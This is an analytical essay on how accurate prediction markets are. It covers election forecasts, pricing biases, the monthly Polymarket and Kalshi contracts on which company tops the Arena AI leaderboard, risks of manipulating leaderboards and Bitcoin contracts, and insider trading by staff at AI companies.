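### Two verdicts on the 2024 election

The two best-known studies of the 2024 US election seem to contradict each other. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limits each trader's stake, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three. According to a later summary of the paper, these figures are for the eve of the election.

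The exchanges listed different types of contracts, though, and many on Polymarket and Kalshi were niche, such as those on the exact size of a candidate's lead or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that after Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Polymarket and Kalshi no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both. With the same adjustment, markets with more trading were no more accurate than others. Nechepurenko's conclusion that the most visible platform forecast worst is too strong, because it relies on the unadjusted ranking.

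The percentage of correct calls is a crude measure because it depends on which events an exchange lists. If an exchange listed only events with a 67% chance and priced them all perfectly, it would be right 67% of the time. An exchange that listed only near-certainties could easily reach 93%. Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, objected that the study should have measured calibration, and said Kalshi's prices are almost perfectly calibrated.

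Clinton told DL News in reply that accuracy was not the main point. Contracts on the same presidential race had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. A Trump contract and a Harris contract should cost $1 together, but they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. Traders seemed to react to one another as well as to news.

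Some of these gaps may have been too small to exploit. If the two contracts cost 99 cents together, a trader who buys both earns one cent before fees and can't use the money until the election. Still, when prices on two exchanges imply different probabilities for the same event, at least one is wrong, and news reports often quote only one.

Crane and Strumpf (2026) reach a much more favorable verdict in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They compared forecasts of the same races over the same days, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other market-based forecasters without PredictIt's low limit had better average Brier scores than three leading poll-based models. In all seven battleground states and in a group of nineteen Senate races, Kalshi also beat the two poll-based models that published state forecasts.

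The presidential scores are less decisive than they look because they all depend on the result of one election. For each score, the table below gives the constant forecast that would have earned it and the score that same forecast would have received if Kamala Harris had won.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent steady chance for Trump | Score of that forecast if Harris had won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
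| Four markets without a low limit | 0.166–0.185 | 57–59% | 0.32–0.35 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | 51% | 0.26 |
| FiveThirtyEight and The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 50% | 0.25 |

The markets scored better because they gave Trump several more points than the poll models did. That may have reflected better information, but one election is not enough to distinguish that from luck, and scoring the forecasts every day for a month counts the same result many times. The seven states add less evidence than their number suggests, because Trump won all of them and polling errors tend to be similar across states. The Senate races are a better test. A trader who trusted a poll model and bet against Kalshi's prices in those races would have roughly broken even, so the market's advantage was small.

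Polymarket did badly on the closely related question of who would win the popular vote. A week before the election, it put Harris's chance at 73%, but Trump won. In Mancino and colleagues' data, the contract on Trump winning the popular vote was at 28 cents, for a Brier score of 0.52. The contract on him winning the presidency was at 67 cents, for a score of 0.11.

PredictIt's ranking depends heavily on the measure used. It had the best record in Clinton and Huang's count of correct calls but ranked last of the five markets in Crane and Strumpf's comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that Crane had earlier calculated a "margin of inefficiency" of 11.08% for PredictIt and 1.33% for Polymarket. A small exchange can call most questions correctly because they are easy and still price a close race poorly.

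Other comparisons favor different markets. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine platforms to see whose price moved first. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery in the presidential race, with Polymarket leading over five-minute intervals and Betfair over hourly ones. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index gave better forecasts than polls or prediction markets. Those options trade in a huge market where many people are hedging.

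### Partisans and frequent traders

Crane and Strumpf's stronger evidence is about who set the prices. It weighs against critics who argued before the election that young men who like cryptocurrency would push the price toward Trump. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30, but they tended to live in Democratic areas. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris.

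People who bet on the candidate they liked had little influence on Polymarket's prices. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbors voted. Among casual traders, the share taking a given side differed by about 7 percentage points between Democratic and Republican areas. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, an older idea that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price even if most participants bet on the candidate they like.

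The most active traders, with over 5,000 trades each, placed 64% of their money in the main contract on Trump and had the highest returns. Those returns are weaker evidence of skill, because anyone who favored Trump did well that year. Frequent trading also isn't the same as skill. Many frequent traders on Kalshi held positions on both sides of a contract, as market makers do. The Polymarket study instead classified accounts by whether they beat chance.

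Active traders may be less able to correct prices when they cannot bet much. In 2016, PredictIt limited each person to $850 per contract. Registered Republicans there placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%. If a partisan crowd pushes a contract's price 10 cents too low, to 50 cents, a trader with $850 can buy 1,700 shares and expect to earn $170. That may be too little to pay for serious research, and it takes many such traders to outweigh the crowd.

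The markets were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's free, public, poll-based model in one group of races. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives. People traded less than $250,000 on them in total, or about $10,000 a contract, which was not enough to make the prices as accurate as the model. The model had a Brier score of 0.192, against 0.241 for Kalshi, which is barely better than saying 50% every time.

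### Cheap contracts on unlikely events

*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events given a certain probability happened about that often, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Metaculus has no traders, so forecasts can be well calibrated without trading.

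Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a weak test, because a forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. A market can also look well calibrated overall when opposite mistakes in different subjects cancel out.

On Kalshi, contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced. This pattern, known as the favorite-longshot bias, has long been seen in horse race betting. It affects both traders who post offers and those who accept them, but those who accept them do worse. People with more extreme opinions are more willing to pay extra to trade at once. Modest disagreement among traders, combined with a slight tendency to overestimate small chances, is enough to produce the bias.

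When an event is unlikely, a small error in its estimated probability can be large relative to the contract's price. Suppose an event has a 3% chance and its contract costs 5 cents. A buyer loses 40% of the stake on average. A trader who corrects the price by selling has to set aside 95 cents to earn an expected 2 cents, a return of about 2% before fees. If the contract lasts a year, a savings account may pay more, so informed traders may not correct the price.

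These errors also add up. A market on which company will have the best AI model may list eight companies with almost no chance. If each is 2 cents too expensive and all the prices add up to a dollar, the leading companies must be 16 cents too cheap in total. A reader who looks only at the favorite would then see a probability that is too low.

### Better forecasts that lose money

Accurate traders improve prices only if they stay in the market, so it matters whether they profit from being accurate. With Hanson's trading program, a forecaster who moves the price to their own estimate expects a profit equal to the improvement in the price's score under the program's scoring rule. Polymarket and Kalshi use order books instead, where a forecaster's profit also depends on how many contracts they buy and at what price.

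Gu and colleagues derived a formula for this case. Using the Brier score, let q be the market price, p the trader's forecast and t the true chance. Suppose the trader buys 2(p − q) contracts, or a fixed multiple of that number. Before costs, the expected profit is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price. The last term depends only on how far the trader disagrees with the market. The trader must reduce the total by the extra cost of buying as the price rises.

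Suppose the price is 60 cents, the forecast is 70%, the true chance is 68%, and the order is 5,000 times as large, so that the trader buys 1,000 contracts. The gain from accuracy is $30 and the gain from disagreement is $50. If the order pushes the price evenly from 60 to 70 cents, the contracts cost $50 more than they would have at 60 cents, and the trader keeps $30. Hanson's design guarantees that the trader keeps exactly the gain from accuracy, because the cost of moving the price cancels the gain from disagreement.

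In a thinner order book, the same purchase might push the price to 80 cents. The extra cost would then be $100, and the trader would lose $20 despite having a much better forecast than the market's. An order for 400 contracts would have earned $16. But the trader doesn't know that the true chance is 68%, so they can't calculate the best order size in advance.

A good forecaster can lose even when trading costs nothing, if they choose the wrong bets. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which could be three companies competing for first place:

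| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast is bad but slightly closer to the truth than the market is. The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing bets that assumes the forecast is correct. A trader with $1,000 who follows it spends $640 on A, $320 on B and $40 on C. The expected payout is $720, so the trader loses $280 on average.

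Under Gu and colleagues' rule, the trader bets on the differences between forecast and price. On a similar scale, the trader sells 320 contracts on A, buys 440 on B and sells 120 on C. Selling A earns $224 on average, buying B breaks even and selling C loses $84, so the expected profit is $140. Gu and colleagues proved that this is essentially the only kind of betting rule that makes money whenever the forecast beats the price, if trading costs are low enough.

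Accurate people who lose money on thin order books may leave, and the price then loses their information.

### From elections and sports to AI

Most of this evidence comes from sports, politics and cryptocurrency, which made up 92% of Polymarket's volume in Mancino and colleagues' data. Asterisk counts about $25 million in markets on which laboratory will have the top AI model, roughly 0.05% of the two exchanges' combined volume over about the same period. Three percent of Polymarket's accounts is 54,000, but 3% of a market with 50 traders is one or two people, so a market that small may have none of the traders who make prices accurate.

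Skill is also harder to develop and detect in AI markets. Sports bettors get thousands of results a year. A trader who wins 55% of even-money bets would need about 380 bets before a typical record could be clearly distinguished from luck. At one contract a month, that would take 32 years. AI traders can bet on several contracts at once, but many of those depend on the same few model releases.

Results on play money are another reason not to generalize from sports. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money markets, but that real money improved forecasts of other events. Sports fans may study their teams without being paid, but fewer people will study an AI benchmark for free.

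Markets on company earnings are a closer comparison, since employees know more than outsiders and professional analysts publish forecasts. In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether firms would beat analysts' estimates. Gomez Cram reports that a day before the earnings announcement, prices were right 78% of the time and analysts 62%. However, companies usually beat the estimates, so always predicting Yes would be a fairer benchmark than the analysts. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues also found that the forecasts implied by these prices were less biased than analysts' but tended to overreact in the short term.

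Higher trading volume might improve accuracy more for some AI questions than for others. Asterisk found no clear link between volume and accuracy in short markets, a group that includes monthly contracts on the leading AI model. Higher volume did go with greater accuracy in longer markets, which include contracts on distant milestones, but a trader who corrects a price there may wait years to be paid. The House races may be the best guide to obscure AI questions. With little money at stake in those races, the market did worse than a public forecast that anyone could have copied.

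## The monthly market on which company has the best AI model

Monthly contracts on which company has the best model are among the busiest on AI. The totals in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. The total through February 2026 is about $110 million, over four times the $25 million that Asterisk counted for such markets. Double counting on Polymarket could explain part of the gap, and Asterisk's filters may explain the rest.

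### What counts as the best model

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces Polymarket's terms for August 2025. The contract paid on the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 August, in the version of the table without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI. The December 2026 version uses Arena's Rank column and breaks ties by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order.

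Kalshi settles its contracts on named models using the same table, but checks it two hours earlier. In October 2026, all three models Kalshi listed lost, while Polymarket paid out on Google.

The exact time of the check can matter. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard on 30 September 2026, the last day of the September contract. 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Argon scored 1,525, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,509. Anthropic still won the September contract, possibly because Argon's score appeared after noon or because Argon did not yet lead the table without style control.

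To turn users' votes into scores, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from pairwise contests, and puts the result on the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If model A leads model B by 400 points, A wins ten votes for every one that B wins. With a 20-point lead, A wins only about 53% of the votes between them, and with a one-point lead, 50.1%. In all three cases, the contract on A's company pays a full dollar and the contract on B's company pays nothing.

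Such small leads are hard to tell from luck. If two models competed only against each other, Arena would need about 1,200 votes to show with fair confidence that a 20-point lead was real, and nearly 10,000 for a 7-point lead.

Arena publishes a margin of error for each score and uses these margins to work out the best and worst rank each model could have. It treats two models as tied if these ranges overlap. Suppose A scores 1,527 and B scores 1,520, each with a margin of error of 6 points. B's true score could be as high as 1,526 and A's as low as 1,521, so either could be first.

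On Kalshi, the model with the highest score wins regardless of the margin of error, unless another model has exactly the same score. Kalshi's rules start from the best rank each model could have, which sounds more careful than Polymarket's approach, but the highest-scoring model's best possible rank is always first, and Kalshi breaks ties by score.

### Two versions of the same table

People who compare two answers tend to prefer the longer one with more headings and lists. Style control estimates how much this preference adds to each model's score and removes it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added the length of the answers and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature, the chance that a voter prefers A becomes

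P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + gz)/400)),

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, g is the number of points that length is worth, and d is now the lead that remains after the adjustment.

Suppose g is 60 points and A's answers are always twice as long as B's, so z is one third. Length then gives A a 20-point advantage. If A leads by 12 points without style control, it trails by 8 points when style control removes that advantage.

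When Li and colleagues first applied the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than the other features.

The adjusted table is probably a better measure of capability, but an imperfect one. Li and colleagues point out that a long answer may also be better, for instance because it explains each step of a calculation. In that case, the adjustment could take away credit that a model deserves.

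Contracts with similar names don't always use the same version of the ranking. Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* describes an August 2026 contract that uses the ranking with style control off. Orrery's *Will OpenAI have the #2 AI model at the end of July* describes a contract on the second-best model, a month earlier, that uses the ranking with style control on. If both types of contract covered the same month, a company ranked first without style control and second with it would count as both best and second-best.

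### GPT-5 and the August 2025 contract

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard the same day. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every Arena category. It also topped a combined index of several benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though its leads were mostly small.

The default table had style control on, but the August contract used the table with it off, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, leaves out the style adjustment and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first on votes from before GPT-5's release.

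Traders disagreed widely about OpenAI's chances. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the prices that some holders paid on Polymarket. One bought No at 26.8 cents, implying a Yes price of about 73 cents. Others bought Yes at 52 cents and at various prices from 16 to 39 cents. Another paid 97.8 cents for No, implying that OpenAI's chance had fallen to about 2%. The prices are undated, but a sharp fall in OpenAI's odds would fit press accounts of the launch.

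In *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, Raab (2025) reported that Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours that month by betting against OpenAI. McCoy noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. He put $4,500 on Gemini to be "Best AI This Month", waited for other traders to reach the same view, and sold.

If the $10,000 was profit, he turned $4,500 into $14,500, so he sold at about 3.2 times his purchase price. Since no contract is worth more than a dollar, he must have paid about 31 cents or less on average. At 25 cents, for example, he would have bought 18,000 contracts and sold them at about 81 cents.

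Kalshi's top-model market was also small, and if McCoy traded there, he accounted for about a tenth or more of its volume in August. He must have bought at least 14,500 contracts and then sold them, which adds 29,000 to the volume. DeFi Rate puts the month's total at about 291,000.

On 31 August, Polymarket's contract paid out on Google, and Kalshi's paid out on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raab put trading that month at around $20 million, but that figure covers AI contracts of every kind. Trading in Polymarket's contract on the best model totalled about $7.5 million over its whole life.

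### What the winners knew

McCoy was an informed trader, but Raab's account shows only that he knew how to read the leaderboard. Someone who spent a week testing GPT-5, decided it was the most capable model available and bet on OpenAI would have lost money.

Speculation worked as economists expect. The price was wrong, a trader profited by correcting it, and within hours the price was a better forecast of what the contract would pay. But the correction contained little news about AI. Google's price more than doubled mostly because traders remembered which version of the table would determine the payout, though a reader who saw the rise might have concluded that GPT-5 was a failure.

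The price depended partly on AI, because traders had to consider what companies might release and how voters would respond. More than three weeks remained until the contract settled, so xAI or another company could have released a model that voters liked more than Gemini. Polymarket traders exchanged $1.7 million of contracts on xAI and $1.3 million on Google.

That summer, in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, called the company's markets a "source of truth" on the likelihood of all events, including progress in AI models. August's market did become a good guide to which company would lead one table on one day, but it did not forecast progress in AI.

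### Google at 97 cents in November 2026

The gap between the contract and AI capability remained fifteen months later. On 24 November 2026, Polymarket gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the month's best model and Anthropic 1.45%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard.

Other rankings from the same month differ. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Neon third overall, behind the same two models.

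Arena's own rankings also differ from one another. The table below lists text scores from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, alongside the ranks 杨 reported from Arena's index of agents, which are models that carry out real tasks for users.

| Model | Company | Text leaderboard | Agent index |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1st (1,527) | 4th |
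| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2nd (1,520) | 11th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 3rd (1,513) | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 7th (1,503) | 1st |

On these text scores, Carbon would win about 53% of votes against Fable 5.2. The 97% price was not necessarily too high, because a lead of this size changes slowly and only a few days remained. The price was a forecast of which company would be ahead, not of the size of its lead.

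Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 1,503 on the same text leaderboard, although Arena had added Opus 4.6 in February. Kalshi's June contract likewise paid out on the "thinking" version of Opus 4.6, even though three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, were on the leaderboard by then. Voters with everyday questions probably could not see the newer models' improvement or preferred the older model's style, since it is unlikely that all three were less capable.

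Anthropic began April at 54% on Polymarket and rose to 93.5% after it launched Opus 4.7, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. Anthropic won, but the model in first place at the end of the month was Opus 4.6, not the one whose launch had moved the price.

### Could a reader have made the same forecast?

A forecaster with no market could start by predicting that last month's winner would win again. From August 2025 to October 2026, the winner of Polymarket's monthly market changed only twice, from Google to Anthropic in February 2026 and back to Google in October. That prediction would have been right in 12 of the 14 months after August 2025.

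In April the rule did better than the market's opening price, because Anthropic had won in March and traders gave it only a 54% chance. In October the market did much better. The rule still favored Anthropic, but by mid-month Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic 23%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Argon had already taken first place on the leaderboard, though, so anyone who checked it could have made the same prediction.

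A fair test would compare prices with Arena's current rankings several weeks before each contract settles, when a forecast is most useful. In the last week of a month, the price mostly reflects the rankings already on Arena's website.

### Too short and too poorly measured

Asterisk doubts that these markets can help anyone make a decision, such as a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker writing rules for AI. Kalshi has run contracts on the best AI of the week, but Asterisk argues that few decisions depend on which AI leads a table for seven days. It also objects that Arena relies on votes instead of objective scores on tasks, and says AI experts don't consider this a credible measure. It concludes that the exchanges run these markets for the people who bet on them.

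The complaint that a monthly market covers too short a period is hard to answer, because a company that signs a one-year contract with an AI supplier needs to know how models will compare over the whole year.

The case for Arena is stronger than Asterisk makes it. Arena's users ask new questions every day, so the test can change as people find new uses for AI, while a fixed exam becomes outdated. Votes also reflect more than style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto who studied demand among Arena's users, estimated that better model intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and a larger share for technical tasks such as coding. A company building a chatbot for the public also needs to know what people like.

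Anyone can check the results of these contracts, and a new one arrives every month, so outsiders can build a record of how accurate the prices are. Exchanges could keep those advantages and fix many of the contracts' other problems by offering versions based on a broader index, six months or a year ahead. Asterisk itself says better markets could emerge, because people want forecasts about new technology. It is less clear whether enough bettors would trade them, since Polymarket volume in the existing market has already fallen from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026.

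### When traders can change the outcome

In Hanson and Oprea's theory, manipulators can make a price more accurate because they lose money to better-informed traders. That reasoning fails if a manipulator can change the result itself, because the manipulator then makes money and the traders who researched the question lose it.

Dai and colleagues model a contract that pays if an asset, such as Bitcoin, finishes above a certain price. A manipulator buys the contract and then, just before the contract settles, buys Bitcoin to push its price above that level. Bitcoin dealers can't tell whether a late order comes from the manipulator or from someone with real news. If they expect frequent manipulation, they react less to late orders and each attempt moves the price less, so the manipulator earns most by manipulating only some of the time.

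In this model, Bitcoin's price becomes less informative because late orders are no longer much evidence of what Bitcoin is worth. Trading Bitcoin gets cheaper, since dealers have less reason to fear that a late buyer knows more than they do. Ordinary buyers of the contract bear the cost, because dealers who see purchases of the contract discount late Bitcoin orders on the same side, which makes that side slightly less likely to win. The manipulator can make up for this by pushing Bitcoin's price, but other buyers can't.

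Dai and colleagues then looked for this behavior around Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which launched in February 2026. In the last ten seconds before settlement, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50%. Prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which would not happen if the orders reflected real news. In the rounds that looked most manipulated, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal rounds.

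The study identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Those 821 made $8.2 million in about two months, mostly from small traders. Because the study picked them by their profits, some may just have been lucky. The burst of trading before settlement and the reversal afterwards are better evidence of manipulation, since neither depends on which traders made money.

Longer contracts are harder to manipulate because the price has more time to move too far from the contract's threshold for a manipulator to change the result. Suppose a manipulator can move Bitcoin's price by $10, and the price's random movements over five minutes have a standard deviation of $50. The manipulator changes the result only if Bitcoin would otherwise have finished less than $10 on the wrong side of the threshold, which happens about 8% of the time. Over fifteen minutes, the standard deviation is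 about $87 and the chance falls to 4.6%. Over a day, the chance is about 0.5%.

The data fit this pattern. In the fifteen-minute contracts, trading rose by only about 7% before settlement, and Dai and colleagues found no effect on the price. Settling on an average price also helps. Polymarket began doing this for the five-minute contracts in August 2026 and soon set the averaging window at 60 seconds, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The accounts that the study flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the next 79 days.

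A contract on the best AI model runs for a month, but its length protects it only if the result is not close at the end. In the week to 22 November, two points separated seventh place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard. If the leading companies were that close, a very small change in the scores would decide the whole payout.

Arena's scores combine votes from many days, so a few late votes have little effect. A new model or a change in Arena's methods can still alter the ranking suddenly. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from a new source and warned that scores might shift slightly. Contracts that paid out based on a company's average position over the last two weeks of the month would depend less on any one day's ranking.

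### Weaknesses in the leaderboard

Researchers have found several reasons to distrust small differences in Arena scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes and 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, which raised their scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. Singh and colleagues conclude that companies can end up fitting their models to Arena without making them better in general.

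Several of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Arena has disputed some of the criticism, but since September 2025 it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people have voted on the models after release.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that any ranking, not just Arena's, is open to manipulation if it uses the Bradley-Terry formula and accepts votes, questions or models from the public. This is true even if the people who run the ranking are honest. In tests on past Arena votes, nearly every model could gain places, and some gained dozens. Models already near the top were harder to move. The paper also proposes defenses.

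The contract depends only on which company ranks first, and that ranking can be fragile too. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that changes to well under 1% of the votes could replace the leader in several sets of past votes. It took far more changes to put a new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. A contract that paid only for a lead that large would therefore be safer, but in a close month it would have no winner.

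These tests used fixed collections of old votes, and the live site has defenses that the tests did not include. In September 2025, for instance, Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal.

No bettor is known to have manipulated Arena's ranking to win a contract. None of the three studies reports a case, and Arena's announcement of its filter described the votes it removes as arbitrary and didn't mention betting. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would find it hard to detect a case. Dai and colleagues could follow suspected manipulators because Polymarket's trades are public, but nobody outside Arena can easily match its voters to betting accounts.

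AI companies also have more to gain from the result than bettors do. Someone who holds 20,000 contracts on a company, bought at 40 cents each, makes $12,000 if that company finishes first. Finishing first can bring the company customers, publicity and investment, and it had those reasons to chase a high score before anyone bet on the leaderboard. A company can also legitimately change the winner by releasing a better model before the end of the month, and people who know the release date in advance can use that knowledge to bet.

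## AI company insiders who trade on what they know

Staff at an AI company may know weeks ahead when it will release a model and how well the model performs. They can profit from that knowledge by trading contracts on release dates. Their trades also move the price toward the actual outcome, so some AI forecasts may be accurate because employees broke their company's rules by trading.

### Cases at OpenAI and Google

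OpenAI has confirmed one case. In February 2026, Wired reported that the company had fired an employee who, according to its applications chief, Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders don't know whether the bets concerned an AI model, made money or moved a price.

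The other OpenAI cases are inferences from Polymarket's public trading records. The data firm Unusual Whales examined bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The flagged bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after Altman's removal in November 2023, a new wallet bet on his return, made over $16,000 and never traded again.

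The most suspicious cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $23,800 each. Few casual bettors stake that much as soon as they open an account. Still, the wallets could belong to 13 employees, to one, or to nobody at OpenAI, since journalists and business partners also hear about launches in advance. To judge the pattern, one would also need to know how many new wallets bet as heavily on launches that didn't happen.

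The Information reported a smaller case in December 2025. A handful of Polymarket accounts bet, over about a week, that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The accounts' link to OpenAI is only suspected, though their bets and profits are on record.

Prices can also jump because of a leak that outsiders notice. Miller (2026) reports in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* that Polymarket's price for a GPT-5.5 announcement by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week that April, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Traders who watch for such leaks can look like insiders. A suspicious bet may also look ordinary beside the rest of a trader's record. When The New York Times questioned one trader's winning bets on US Senate races in November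 2026, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations.

The most detailed allegations concern a Google employee, though the bets were not about AI. In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with using confidential data to bet on Google's annual list of popular searches. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), alleges that Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Almost all the bets, which covered at least 23 contracts, were correct. If nearly all the money went on winning contracts, they cost about 70 cents each on average, so much of the money backed outcomes that traders already thought likely.

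Prosecutors claim that on 27 November the engineer found that the singer D4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the most searched person of the year, and began betting within hours. Market prices at the time implied that D4vd had almost no chance of topping the list, according to Law Commentary's *Google Engineer Accused of Using Confidential Search Data*. Google said the engineer had used a tool available to all its employees, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). If so, thousands of other employees could have placed the same bets.

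### The argument for letting insiders trade

The price on D4vd was near zero when the event was about to happen, which is almost the worst forecast a market can make. Outsiders were unlikely to correct it through research, but an insider who raised the price to 90 cents would have cut the forecast's Brier score from nearly 1 to 0.01.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, defended such trading in 2025, telling Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). Robin Hanson has likewise argued that insiders should be free to trade if the purpose of a prediction market is an accurate price.

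Some evidence suggests that insiders bring information to Polymarket. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* examined bets of at least $2,500 on contracts that cost 35 cents or less. Only 14% of these long shots won overall, but 52% won in military and defense markets. With a win rate that high at those prices, some of the bettors probably knew what was coming, but the data don't show which ones.

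Other traders can copy an insider's bet, so even an insider with little money may move a price a long way. Hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, someone placed a suspicious bet on US military action. A bot and a large trader then copied it, staking $300,000 between them, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, argues the opposite. In Semafor's *Kalshi investigates insider trading in a first for prediction markets*, he says that people won't use markets they don't trust, and that without those people "we don't get pricing accuracy". Kalshi had just reported an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast to federal authorities. The exchange has a commercial interest in looking trustworthy, but in one economic model, fear of insiders does drive other traders away.

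### Why fear of insiders widens the gap

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the model in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (1985). Its market makers trade with one person at a time, without knowing whether that person is informed, whereas Kyle's see only the total of all orders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, as Nechepurenko summarizes it, the gap between market makers' buying and selling prices covers what they expect to lose to informed traders.

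Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company releases a model this month, and the chance of that is 50%. Of every 100 orders, 10 come from insiders who know the answer and 90 from people betting for fun, who buy and sell equally often. The market maker receives 55 buy orders if the release is coming and 45 if it isn't. A buy order therefore implies a 55% chance of a release, so the market maker has to charge 55 cents to break even. For the same reason, it pays sellers only 45 cents.

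In general, if the chance is p and insiders place a share m of the orders, the market maker's prices are

selling price = p(1 + m)/(1 − m + 2pm)

buying price = p(1 − m)/(1 + m − 2pm).

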